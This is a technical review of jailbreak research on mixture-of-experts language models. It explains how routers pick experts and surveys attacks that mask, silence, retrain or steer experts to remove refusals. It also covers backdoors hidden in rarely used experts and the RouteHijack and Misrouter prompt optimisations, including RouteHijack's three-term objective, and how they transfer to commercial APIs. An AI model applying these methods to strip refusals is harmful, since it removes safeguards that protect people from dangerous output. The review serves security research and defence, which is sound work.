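# Routing attacks on mixture-of-experts language models and their transfer to commercial APIs

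## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts, and what an attacker can reach

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model has layers that contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. In each of these layers, a small network called the router scores the experts and selects which ones run. This lets a developer build a model that has a very large number of parameters (the numerical values set during training) but uses only as much computation on each piece of text as a far smaller model.

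Because the input determines which experts run, people who control the input can try to influence the selection. Researchers have used this to weaken models' refusals of harmful requests, to disturb or read other users' requests, to slow a service down, and to hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Most of these experiments used open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Commercial services are harder targets because customers can only send prompts and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). There is much less evidence that attacks prepared on open models work on these services.

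### Inside the layer

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers. In each layer, attention first combines information from different tokens, and then each token's vector passes through a feed-forward network. In a dense model, every token uses the whole network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces this network with a set of experts, each usually a feed-forward network itself.

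The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues gave it the sparse form used today in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). They kept four experts active per input while increasing the total number of experts. Their largest version, with 4,096 experts, had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) 24% lower than that of ordinary networks with a similar computing budget.

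*RouterInterp* (2026) sets out the standard computation. Write $x$ for the vector of one token and $N$ for the number of experts. The router is a matrix, and multiplying it by $x$ yields one score $h_i$ for each expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

Top-k routing then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest values, a set $T$, and skips all the others. Each selected expert $E_i$ processes $x$, and the layer adds up the results, each multiplied by its weight:

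$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Implementations differ in how they compute the experts' weights. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) uses a version that applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, so their weights sum to one, and that may add random noise to the scores before selection.

Some designs add shared experts, which process every token and so still run when an attacker changes the routing. The MoE version of Gemma 4, an open model family from Google, has both routed and shared experts. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, every MoE layer selects eight experts from 128 and also runs one shared expert, and each token uses about 3.8 billion of the model's 25.2 billion parameters. Choosing eight experts from 128 allows about 1.4 trillion selections in a single layer, and the model has 30 layers.

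The router selects experts separately for each token in every MoE layer. By then, attention has usually mixed information from earlier tokens into $x$, so extra words in a prompt can change the routing of later tokens, including those in the answer. Prompt-based attacks rely on this effect.

### A small change near the cut-off

In a layer with four experts and top-2 routing, a token with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1 goes to the first and second experts. If a change in the prompt raises the third score to 1.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the token goes to the first and third experts instead.

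| Expert | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.43 (selected) | 2.0 | 0.41 (selected) |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.26 (selected) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.28 (selected) |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Before the change, the layer's output is $0.43\,E_1(x) + 0.26\,E_2(x)$, and afterwards it is $0.41\,E_1(x) + 0.28\,E_3(x)$. Expert 3's probability rises only from about 0.24 to 0.28, but its weight in the output rises from 0 to 0.28, and expert 2 drops out. The switch happens when expert 3's score passes 1.5, and on either side of that point small changes in the score have small effects on the output. Raising expert 4's score by 0.2 would not change the selection, because expert 4 needs to gain more than 1.4. An attacker therefore has the best chance with tokens for which two experts have close scores, one just above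 the cut-off and one just below. Even then, the output changes only to the extent that the two experts process the token differently.

Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but reported that they had caused no trouble in practice. They were thinking of training, where nobody is looking for inputs near a jump.

The jumps also make gradient-based attacks harder. A gradient describes how the output would respond to a very small change in each input value, and automated searches for adversarial prompts use it to decide which tokens to replace. While the third score is 1.4, expert 3 does not run, so the gradient contains no information about what it would contribute. If the softmax covers only the selected experts, the derivative of the output with respect to the third score is exactly zero. If it covers all four, a small derivative remains, but only because a higher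 third score reduces the weights of experts 1 and 2.

Expert selection only partly blocks gradients. As Shazeer and colleagues pointed out, gradients still pass through the selected experts and their weights back to the input. They describe the current selection well, but not what would happen if the router chose different experts. The router's scores also vary smoothly with the input, even though the selection does not. *RouteHijack* (Xu and Belguith, 2026) bases its attack on this smoothness. An attacker who can compute the scores can target them directly instead of waiting for an effect to appear in the output.

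### Why training spreads tokens across experts

Without a correction during training, a router tends to settle on a few favourites. Shazeer and colleagues explained why: the experts that the router prefers early on receive more training, improve faster, and so attract still more tokens, while the rest stay undertrained. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a common form:

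$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i P_i$$

$D_i$ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and one selection per token, the term equals 1 when the experts are used perfectly evenly and 4 when the router sends every token to the same expert with full confidence. Training lowers this term together with the model's prediction error.

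Shazeer and colleagues used two penalties, one on the total weight each expert receives and another on the number of examples it receives. They needed both because an expert that receives many examples at small weights can strain its hardware even when all experts have the same total weight.

Experts can specialise even when they are used equally often. Shazeer and colleagues found that theirs specialised strongly by syntax and meaning. The penalty applies to averages over a batch of training text, so the router can still send most of a particular prompt's tokens to a handful of experts. An attacker can search for such prompts.

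### Levels of access

An attacker's control over routing depends on their access to the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls every step of the computation. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He et al., 2026) describes earlier attacks of this kind as adding a term to an expert's score before the softmax. A term of minus infinity removes the expert, and a finite one makes its selection more or less likely. In the four-expert example, removing expert 2 always gives its place to expert 3. Some attacks go further and switch off individual neurons within an expert. Such experiments can reveal a good deal about how a model works, but they cannot be run on a model hosted on somebody else's servers.

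An attacker may also train or fine-tune a model and then distribute it, which endangers anyone who downloads and uses it. Xu and Belguith describe a backdoor in experts that ordinary inputs rarely activate. The backdoor leaves the model's general performance intact.

A customer of a hosted service has less control, but may share hardware with other customers. Servers process many requests together because large batches use processors more efficiently. If a batch holds $b$ tokens and each goes to $k$ of $N$ experts, an expert receives $kb/N$ tokens on average. With 1,024 tokens and eight of 128 experts, that is 64. If a server caps the number of tokens per expert (the expert capacity) or spreads experts over several processors, one customer's routing can affect another's results or waiting time.

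The weakest attacker is a customer who can only send prompts and read the answers, as is the case for nearly everyone who uses a commercial service. This attacker cannot see the router scores, the gradients, or which experts ran.

### Surrogates and transfer

Attackers usually get around this limit by optimising an input on an open model, called the surrogate, to which they have full access. They then submit the input to the target, the model or service they want to attack. If it succeeds there without further optimisation, it has transferred. For instance, Fei and colleagues optimised prompts on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

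Xu and Belguith distinguish three relations between the surrogate and the target. In the white-box setting, the target is the surrogate itself, which is realistic where a company hosts an unmodified open model. In the grey-box setting, the target is a fine-tuned relative of the surrogate. Xu and Belguith consider this common because many companies build products on open models. They cite a figure of 63% of organisations using open-source AI, though this does not show how many of those models are MoE. In the black-box setting, the attacker can reach the target only through queries, and the target may differ from the surrogate in size, number of experts, safety training and filters. In all three settings, the attacker sends the target only a prompt, and the labels describe how much the attacker knew about the target while preparing it.

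Much of the optimisation builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023. The attacker attaches a string of tokens to a harmful request and fixes an opening for the answer, typically a phrase of agreement. GCG then searches for the string that makes this opening most probable. It repeatedly uses gradients to propose replacement tokens and keeps those that raise the probability. Xu and Belguith argue that the method is poorly suited to MoE models, because top-k selection disrupts the gradients and because GCG optimises for the output and influences the choice of experts only indirectly. They add that a model may begin with the agreeable phrase and refuse a sentence later, a weakness that has little to do with routing. Their description of GCG as "fundamentally limited" on MoE models seems too strong. In the white-box tests of Fei and colleagues, plain GCG succeeded on 76% of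 one set of requests against Qwen1.5-MoE, an open model from Alibaba, and on none against gpt-oss-20b. Both models use top-k routing, so the selection step alone cannot explain the difference.

### What counts as a success

Percentages like these are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge rules the attack successful. The requests come from fixed collections of harmful queries, here AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and the judge is often another language model. Fei and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier that marks a response as safe or unsafe.

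Their own definition of success is stricter than that label, because it requires an answer that does not refuse and is informative enough to serve the harmful request, whereas the classifier checks for unsafe content. They still use the label because they observed that empty or incoherent answers are less likely to count as unsafe. There is reason for caution, since at least 6% of the answers in one of their experiments must have counted as both refusals and successful attacks. In that experiment, they disabled experts in Qwen1.5-MoE that were often active on harmful queries, and reported a refusal rate of 92% on AdvBench and an ASR of 14%, which add up to 106%.

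Sample size also matters. The AdvBench figures in their tables move in steps of two percentage points, which is how much a single answer would shift the ASR in a sample of 50 requests. An ASR should also be compared with the rate for plain requests. With no attack at all, the judge counted answers to 6% of the AdvBench requests as unsafe for Mistral-Large, one of the commercial targets.

### Which commercial models have a router to attack

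A prompt can steer a target's routing only if the target has experts to choose between. The clearest confirmation from a developer is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which describes the model as a sparse MoE transformer. Gemini 3 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the Pro card for its architecture. Google DeepMind presents later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026), as further iterations of the Gemini 3 family, so they are likely MoE models too, although descent is weaker evidence than a statement about the model itself. It does not settle the design of Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu announced as Google's latest frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

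The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (December 2024) also identifies two of Alibaba's proprietary hosted models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, as MoE models. It covers only the Qwen2.5 generation.

A model's family name doesn't reliably show whether it is an MoE model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Google models that includes both dense and MoE versions. The version with about 26 billion parameters is an MoE model that selects eight of 128 experts, while the 31-billion-parameter version is dense. Anyone who picks a surrogate by family could easily pair an MoE model with a dense one.

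In the most direct test of transfer to commercial services, Fei and colleagues class all six of their targets as MoE: GPT-4o mini, Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Turbo, Phi-4, Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-Chat-V3. However, the expert counts in their table of models are for the surrogates, not the targets. They also name OpenAI's GPT series as an example of MoE design, but they cite the model card for the open gpt-oss models, which is not evidence about GPT-4o mini. A closed model should be classed as MoE only if its developer has said it is, and otherwise listed as "undisclosed". This affects how to interpret the results, because a dense model has no router to steer. If a target turned out to be dense, a prompt that succeeded against it would have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt whose wording gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

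The word "router" can also mean a system that chooses between complete models. Some services use one to forward each query to a single model, for example to save money on easy questions. The router in an MoE layer works inside one model and chooses experts for each token. Either kind of router can be used without the other. R2A, an attack from 2026, pushes services that choose between models towards their more expensive ones, so it does not involve experts.

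## Does refusal depend on which experts are chosen?

Most routing attacks assume that an MoE model's refusals come from a small group of its experts. If so, steering tokens away from that group should stop the refusals and leave the model otherwise working normally. RouteHijack and Misrouter, which try to steer tokens through the prompt alone, rely on this assumption, as do attacks that switch off experts in a downloaded model.

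A competing explanation is that the router picks experts mainly by subject. A question about explosives might then go to much the same experts whether the model answers or refuses. The refusal would come from what those experts compute, or from parts of the model that process every token, such as attention. Steering the router would still change the model's behaviour, but largely by sending tokens to experts that handle the subject badly.

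### How researchers look for refusal-associated experts

Profiling an expert means recording how often the router selects it on chosen sets of prompts. The simplest version counts selections on harmful prompts. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) ranks experts by the average share of a harmful prompt's tokens that each one receives. But some experts receive many tokens on almost any text. Suppose one expert receives 30% of the tokens in harmful prompts and 29% in harmless ones, while another receives 4% and 1%. Counting selections on harmful prompts ranks the first expert far higher, even though its share is nearly the same for harmful and harmless prompts.

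Subtracting the rate on harmless prompts deals with this. SteerMoE, a method from Fayyaz and colleagues, uses such differences to select experts, then forces them on or off. But collections of harmful and harmless prompts usually also differ in subject, wording and length. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) took its harmful prompts from AdvBench and its harmless ones from AEGIS2.0, so some of the difference in routing may reflect how each collection phrases things. Even so, in each of five open models, four to seven of the ten experts used most on harmful prompts were also among the ten used most on harmless prompts.

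te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *Large Language Lobotomy*, controlled for wording by giving each of 390 harmful prompts a harmless twin with as few changes as possible. A question about making a bomb became one about making a cake. The opening tokens of the twins went to nearly the same experts. Routing differed most at the last tokens, even where the token itself was the same question mark. A small classifier that saw only the sequence of selected experts could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with 93% accuracy on average.

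Routing therefore carries information about the request in a prompt. It is less clear whether it carries information about refusal, because the paired prompts differ in subject, such as bombs and cakes, and the models refused nearly all the harmful ones. A classifier trained on these pairs cannot separate the subject, the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse.

In *SAFEX*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish experts that detect harmful content from experts that control refusal. They compared plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests. They reasoned that experts consistently active on both detect harmful content, while experts active only on the plain requests control refusal. To avoid depending on one sample of prompts, they drew several and kept only the experts that ranked high in all of them. This comparison holds the underlying request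 constant, but a jailbreak changes the wording and usually the answer too. Because their counts include the answer's tokens, an expert that helps write the refusal can look like one that caused it.

*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a refusal with a compliant answer to the same prompt, which removes any differences between prompts. The two answers still contain different words, though, and wording affects which experts are chosen.

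Siddiky and colleagues measured sensitivity instead of counting how often each expert runs. For each expert, they calculated how much small changes in the router weights that select it would change the model's prediction error. An expert that rarely runs can still score highly. As they point out, this score doesn't measure refusal either, because it is based on how well the model predicts the prompt's tokens. Learning what an expert contributes to refusals requires intervening on it and observing the effect.

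### Switching experts off

The table lists the main interventions. The studies used different models, prompts and judges, so small differences between rows mean little. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects.

| Study | Intervention | Share changed | Effect on harmful requests | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Mask 2 to 12 experts | 0.2–0.8% of experts | Refusal rate down 20 to 22 points on four models | MMLU from 69.9% to 45.4% when Zhang and colleagues re-ran the method |
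| SteerMoE, re-run by Zhang and colleagues | Force experts on or off | Varies | ASR from 3.1% to 47.1% on five models | MMLU from 69.9% to 59.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Disable neurons inside experts | About 3% of neurons in the targeted layers | ASR from 7.4% to 64.9% on eight models | "Limited" loss, by their own account |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Silence experts step by step | 19.5% of experts on average | ASR from 7.3% to 70.4% on eight models | Down 3.5 points on average over five benchmarks |
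| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tune 5 to 8 experts with the router frozen | 0.12–0.95% of parameters | ASR from 3.1% to 78.6% on five models | MMLU from 69.9% to 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues lowered refusal rates by masking a few experts, which stops the router from ever selecting them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, they masked 12 of 6,144 experts and the refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 71.6%. In Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, masking two of 256 lowered it from 70.8% to 51.2%. The choice of experts mattered more than their number. When they chose 15 experts in Qwen3 without the repeated sampling and masked those, the refusal rate fell by only seven percentage points. With the 12 "control" experts masked, Qwen3 still refused about seven in ten harmful requests, so most of its refusals don't depend on those experts.

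A model that refuses less often may still not give useful answers, so Zhang and colleagues scored answers at three levels: unsafe according to a classifier, unsafe and coherent, and unsafe, coherent, specific and on topic. Scores at the strictest level matched human annotators' judgments on 94.7% of 150 sampled answers. On average, the masking method from *SAFEX* produced unsafe output on 28.9% of requests but met the strictest standard on only 6.6%. For SteerMoE, the figures were 47.1% and 12.9%. Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method and used default settings, so better tuning might close some of the gap. Still, on every model, most of both methods' successes failed the quality checks, and both methods considerably reduced general knowledge, so forced routing often seems to damage the model's answers along with its refusals.

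te Lintelo and colleagues made a stronger case that particular experts matter. They used their classifier to rank experts by how much each pushed a prompt towards the refusal class, then silenced them in that order until the model complied or its output became incoherent. A human reader removed nonsense that the automatic judge had counted as unsafe. Average ASR reached 70.4%. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen experts gave 16.9%, which rules out the simplest objection, that any sufficiently damaged model stops refusing.

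The experiment does not support the idea that refusal sits in a *few* experts. In Qwen3, the ASR peaked with 11.4% of all experts silenced, or about 700, compared with the dozen in *SAFEX*. In Mixtral the figure was 47.7%, and silencing a similar share at random already gave an ASR of 34.7%. The stepwise procedure also gives each request many chances to succeed. When te Lintelo and colleagues silenced a fixed share of the refusal-associated experts all at once, average ASR was 14.7% for the top tenth, 27.5% for the top fifth and 24.8% for the top two-fifths. An attacker running the model on their own machine can keep trying, but the fixed shares are a cleaner test of where refusal comes from, and their results are much weaker.

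The average loss of ability also hides some large changes. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, dropped from 82.0% to 64.8%, while accuracy on a test of simple inference rose from 56.3% to 75.8%. These changes nearly cancel, so the model's average decline is only 0.5 points. The 17-point loss on science questions suggests that the silenced experts were not used only for refusals.

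### Busy experts and influential experts

Siddiky and colleagues suppressed experts in five models, choosing them by activation frequency (the usual profiling method), by their own sensitivity measure, or at random. They then labelled the answers to 100 new harmful prompts by hand. Suppressing experts ranked by sensitivity reduced refusals more than suppressing the same number ranked by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons.

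The gap was widest in OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It initially refused 34 of the prompts, and suppressing the 21 experts with the highest sensitivity scores cut this to 9. Suppressing 21 experts chosen by frequency increased refusals. When Siddiky and colleagues took the same number of frequency-ranked experts from each layer as in the sensitivity-based set, refusals still rose, to 44. In Qwen3, suppressing the 57 most sensitive experts cut refusals from 94 to 74, while suppressing frequency-ranked experts from the same layers cut them only to 93.

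So an expert can be associated with harmful prompts and have almost no influence on refusals, or even reduce them. This weakens attacks and defences that pick experts by counting. It does less damage to the premise that refusal depends on which experts are chosen, because the sensitivity ranking did find experts that mattered. Their effects were modest outside OLMoE, however. At the most effective setting for each model, refusals fell from 82 prompts to 59 in DeepSeek-MoE, from 94 to 82 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 58 to 49 in Mixtral. The answers remained coherent, though Siddiky and colleagues did not measure general ability.

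The Qwen3 results of Siddiky and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those in *SAFEX*. The ten frequency-ranked experts in the first study made a difference of four refusals in 100, while the 12 experts that Lai and colleagues masked in *SAFEX* made a difference of 22 points. Both groups ranked experts by counts, but Siddiky and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas Lai and colleagues compared them with jailbreaks and also counted the tokens of the answer. The second comparison may be better at finding experts involved in refusals, or the different test prompts may explain part of the gap. Either way, a claim about a model's "safety experts" depends heavily on the comparison used to identify them.

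Masking also has a more basic limit as evidence. When an expert is masked, the router selects a replacement, as in the earlier four-expert example, and every later layer receives a different input. A fall in refusals shows that the model relied on the masked expert in some way, but not that the router's choice determines whether an unmodified model refuses or answers. Masking experts that the router selects by subject should also reduce refusals if the refusals arise inside those experts.

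### Changing the experts and leaving the router alone

A better test is to change what happens inside the experts while interfering with their selection as little as possible. Wu and colleagues did this by disabling individual neurons while the model was running. They chose neurons that were much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, both in the experts used most on harmful prompts and in shared experts. The router still sent harmful requests to the experts it would normally choose, at least until the changes reached later layers. Even so, refusals fell sharply, and average ASR rose to 64.9%. This suggests that refusal does not depend mainly on which experts run.

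Te Lintelo and colleagues, two of whom had worked on GateBreaker, compared silencing whole experts with GateBreaker's approach of disabling neurons within them, using the same prompts. Silencing whole experts did better on six of the eight models. On Microsoft's open model Phi-3.5-MoE, however, it reached an ASR of only 29.4%, against 55.6% for disabling neurons, because the model became incoherent too soon. In that model, at least, the same experts seem to support both refusal and ordinary language, so an attacker has to target neurons within those experts to remove refusal without disrupting language.

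Zhang and colleagues froze the router and retrained a handful of experts to comply with harmful requests. They chose experts that were used more on harmful prompts than on ordinary instructions. ASR rose from 3.1% to 78.6% on average, and 50.5% of requests received answers that met their strictest standard, compared with 12.9% for SteerMoE. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, retraining the chosen experts produced high-quality harmful answers to 61.5% of requests, compared with 8.2% for the same number of random experts. Retraining all the experts raised this to 68.5% but cut the model's MMLU score from 58.3% to 15.2%.

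This shows that changing a few experts is enough to remove many refusals without modifying the router. It doesn't show that the original refusals came from those experts, because fine-tuning can install a new tendency to comply that overrides a refusal arising elsewhere. The random control makes it less likely that this explains the entire effect, but the chosen experts also process more of each harmful request, so they may just be a convenient place to install an override.

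Freezing the router doesn't guarantee unchanged routing, because the retrained experts alter the vectors that later routers receive. On harmful prompts, an average of 5.66 of the top eight experts were the same before and after retraining, compared with about seven of eight on coding and translation tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe the routing of harmful prompts as largely preserved. But almost a third of the selected experts changed on these prompts, which are also the ones where behaviour changed, so the routing changes may account for some of the effect.

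When Zhang and colleagues selected experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite by the gradient of the error on a refusal, only 43.0% of requests met the strict standard, against 58.5% when they selected the experts with the highest routing weights on harmful prompts. Siddiky and colleagues found the reverse, but they suppressed experts instead of retraining them. Suppressing an expert helps only if the model depends on it, while retraining one helps if enough of the request passes through it, which favours heavily used experts. Siddiky and colleagues also computed their gradient from the error on the prompt rather than on a refusal.

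### Does the router follow the subject or the refusal?

Zhang and colleagues also made three comparisons of routing in unmodified models. They measured how many of the eight most-used experts in each layer two texts shared, and how far apart the router's probabilities were, with zero meaning identical.

One experiment compared the routing over a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, the two answers shared 7.92 of the eight experts, while refusals of two different harmful prompts shared only 5.34. DeepSeek-V2 showed a similar gap, 7.84 against 5.79. In Qwen3 the gap was much smaller, 7.18 against 6.71, though the router's probabilities still differed far more between prompts than between answers.

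Zhang and colleagues regard this as their best-controlled comparison. It is good evidence that writing a refusal and writing a compliant answer do not require different experts. But these models process text from left to right, so the tokens of identical prompts take the same route whatever follows. The comparison therefore cannot show if the prompt's routing determines whether the model refuses.

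Next they took harmless coding and translation requests and put text in front that prompts the model to refuse. The added text changed little, with coding requests keeping 7.04 of their eight experts and translation requests 7.68. Coding and translation requests that both had the added text shared only 2.93 experts. The router clearly responds to subject, but coding and translation are very different subjects. The test also doesn't show whether a model that refuses a coding task on instruction does the same thing internally as one that refuses a dangerous request.

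In the remaining comparison, which bears most directly on the question, Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones on the same subject, so that a request for a way to steal someone's identity became one for a way to obtain a legal identity. The distance between the router's probabilities for the original and the rewrite was 0.10, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful prompts and 0.23 for random pairs of harmless ones. Changing the intent moved the routing a little over 40% as much as changing the whole request. Zhang and colleagues call this modest, but it seems large enough that routing could matter a good deal. Some of the rewrites changed more than the intent, though. For example, a request for advice on deceiving one's boss became one about getting a good job.

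These results may be compatible with those of te Lintelo and colleagues, who found the largest differences at the last few tokens of the prompt, just before the answer starts. Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, which would dilute a change confined to those few. By the end of the prompt, attention has mixed information from the word "bomb" or "cake" into the vector of the final question mark. The late change in routing might help to produce the refusal, or it might only happen because the model has detected what the user is requesting. Neither comparison can show which explanation is right, because both were made without changing the routing.

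### Refusal signals that bypass the experts

A model might also refuse because of computation in its attention layers. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) examines how much of the refusal signal passes through experts. It starts from a technique that Arditi and colleagues used on dense models. As a token moves through a model, each layer adds the output of its attention and its experts to the token's vector. The technique averages these vectors separately over harmful and harmless prompts, takes the difference as a direction associated with refusal, and subtracts that direction while the model runs.

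This full-layer steering achieved ASRs between 66% and 94% on three MoE models, gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. It doesn't involve choosing experts, which suggests that an attacker with access to the model's internals can weaken its refusals without knowing how it routes tokens.

Marbut and colleagues then calculated directions from the outputs of individual experts. A direction from a single expert, chosen from those with marked routing differences in any layer, achieved 78% of the full-layer ASR on average. At the location where full-layer steering had worked best, a direction from a single expert achieved 54%, and the directions of all the experts selected for each token achieved 61%. These results suggest that individual experts carry a substantial refusal signal. Marbut and colleagues attribute the shortfall at that location to signal that bypasses the layer's experts. Some of this signal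 must come from attention, but some may come from experts in earlier layers, whose output is already part of the token's vector.

The 54% also needs care because it averages simple ratios between ASRs without correcting for harmful requests that the model answers without steering. Without a system prompt (instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), OLMoE complied with 64% of harmful requests before any steering and 90% with full-layer steering. The unsteered model would therefore score 71% on this measure. The average also covers very different models. At the fixed location, steering with one expert recovered 95% or more in OLMoE under every system prompt. In Mixtral it recovered between 1% and 49%, which is no better than leaving the model unsteered.

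The measure can also err in the other direction, because it counts only substantive answers. When gpt-oss-20b was steered with one expert at the fixed location, only 3% of outputs were refusals, but 59% were neither a refusal nor a proper answer. The steering had removed much of the model's ability to respond as well as its refusals.

Adding a safety-related system prompt weakened expert-level steering. At the fixed location, steering recovered 76% of the full-layer attack success rate without a system prompt, but less than half with the more detailed of the two safety prompts. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusals learned in training may depend more on the experts, and refusals prompted by instructions more on attention, which lets those instructions influence later tokens. They did not test attention separately, so this remains a hypothesis. The effect of system prompts matters for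 commercial services, where developers commonly use them.

Marbut and colleagues also checked whether they could have found the right experts from routing statistics. When they counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, gpt-oss-20b's router strongly preferred a small set of experts on harmful prompts. Most of that concentration disappeared when they counted all four experts the model uses for each token. The first count had left out three experts with nearly as much weight as the top one, which had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

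Steering directions taken from experts selected by routing outperformed those from random experts only in gpt-oss-20b, where the average ASR without a system prompt was 32%, compared with 12% for random experts. Selection by routing gave no significant advantage in OLMoE, and random experts did better in Mixtral with either safety-related system prompt. Marbut and colleagues, referring to the two groups proposed in *SAFEX*, note that an expert the router favours on harmful prompts may help to recognise harm without doing much to produce the refusal.

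### What would settle it

The clearest test would separate which experts are chosen from what they compute. Researchers could record which experts each token uses while a model refuses a harmful request, force the model to keep those selections, and then change only what the experts compute. If the refusals disappear, removing them does not require a change of experts. The opposite test would take the selections from a harmless request on the same subject and impose them on the harmful one, without changing the experts themselves. If the model then gives a competent answer, selection alone can decide whether it refuses. Both tests need a control with equally large but random changes, and a judge that distinguishes useful answers from damaged ones.

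Wu et al. and Zhang et al. come closest to the first test, but neither kept the expert selections fixed in later layers. Masking and SteerMoE come closest to the second, but they remove or force particular experts rather than reproduce a route the model would take on its own.

Present evidence better fits the account in which refusals arise largely inside experts that the router would have selected anyway, with a contribution from attention. This account explains why disabling neurons works while the router operates as before, why the model uses the same experts for refusals and compliant answers, and why forced routing damages answer quality so much. The three comparisons by Zhang and colleagues would be weaker evidence alone.

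Routing plays some part in refusal. Silencing or retraining random experts was much less effective than intervening on chosen ones, and most of those choices drew on routing data. Harmful requests seem to pass disproportionately through experts that matter for refusals, though the degree varies by model. In Huawei's Pangu-Pro-MoE, te Lintelo and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 70.3% by silencing 8.7% of experts, and average benchmark scores rose slightly. In Mixtral, they had to silence almost half the experts, and average scores fell by nearly nine points. Models like Pangu-Pro-MoE give routing attacks a definite set of experts to target.

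The harder problem with prompt-based attacks is determining why they succeed. Changing the prompt changes the routing, but it also changes what attention picks up and what each expert receives as input. Any of these changes could explain a successful attack, so showing that the refusal-associated experts ran less often does not establish that routing was the cause.

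## Steering the router through the prompt alone

Two preprints from May 2026 describe attacks that try to steer expert selection through text alone. RouteHijack, by Xu, Belguith and colleagues, adds an optimised string after a harmful request, while Misrouter, by Fei and colleagues, puts one before it. In the white-box experiments, both groups tested their prompts on the same open models they had used to find the strings, so those results do not measure transfer.

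Both attacks raise success rates, substantially on some models, but it is much harder to tell whether they do so because they change the routing.

### From a token to a router score

Extra words in a prompt affect the router through attention, which mixes information from them into the vectors of later tokens. The last prompt token can attend to all the others, and the model uses that token's vector, $x$, to predict the first word of the answer. Expert $i$ gets the score $h_i = w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its row of the router matrix, so changing $x$ changes the scores.

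The selection of experts gives an attacker little guidance on which words to try, because it stays the same until it jumps. But the probabilities the router computes before the top-k cut vary smoothly, and they exist even for experts that don't run. In the earlier four-expert example, raising the third score from 1.4 to 1.49 leaves the selection unchanged but raises the third expert's probability from 0.24 to 0.25. A search can detect that increase and continue in the same direction.

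Both attacks use GCG's search, which runs the model on a batch of candidate strings and keeps the best one. GCG computes gradients from the probability of a chosen answer, and these attacks also compute them from the router's probabilities.

Xu and colleagues write that this bypasses the problem of non-differentiable selection, but that is fully true only in the first MoE layer. A vector that reaches the router in the twentieth layer has already passed through 19 selections, and the gradient is computed as if all of them were fixed. A new token that swaps an expert in the third layer can therefore shift every later score in ways the gradient does not capture. Running the candidates exposes these errors because it measures the actual result, but the search can try only a small share of the possible replacements.

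### RouteHijack's three terms

RouteHijack begins by ranking experts by their association with refusal. Xu and colleagues pair each harmful request with a refusal and with a compliant answer, feed both pairs to the model, and count how often the router selects each expert on the answer's tokens. Experts selected more often in refusals are refusal-associated, while those selected more often in compliant answers might be called compliance-associated. Refusal-associated experts that are also often selected on ordinary text are ranked lower, because steering tokens away from them could damage the model's language.

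As in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the two answers still differ in wording, so an expert that specialises in apologies would rank high even if it had nothing to do with the decision to refuse. The counts also come from the answer, while the search controls routing at the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. The same experts could plausibly matter at both points, and te Lintelo and colleagues did find the largest routing differences at the end of the prompt, but they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones rather than two answers.

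The search then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- **Suppression** is the total probability that the router gives to refusal-associated experts at the last prompt token, averaged over the layers that contain them.
- **Promotion** penalises the search when the total probability of compliance-associated experts falls short of a bound. With a bound of one half, raising the total from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower the penalty, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 would gain nothing. Xu and colleagues chose the bound after seeing runs in which a few such experts took over and the model produced gibberish.
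- **The refusal-word term** penalises the probability of typical refusal words at the start of the answer.

The last term acts on the output and isn't directly connected to routing. Unlike GCG's objective, it doesn't prescribe an opening phrase. The model can begin in any way as long as it avoids refusal words.

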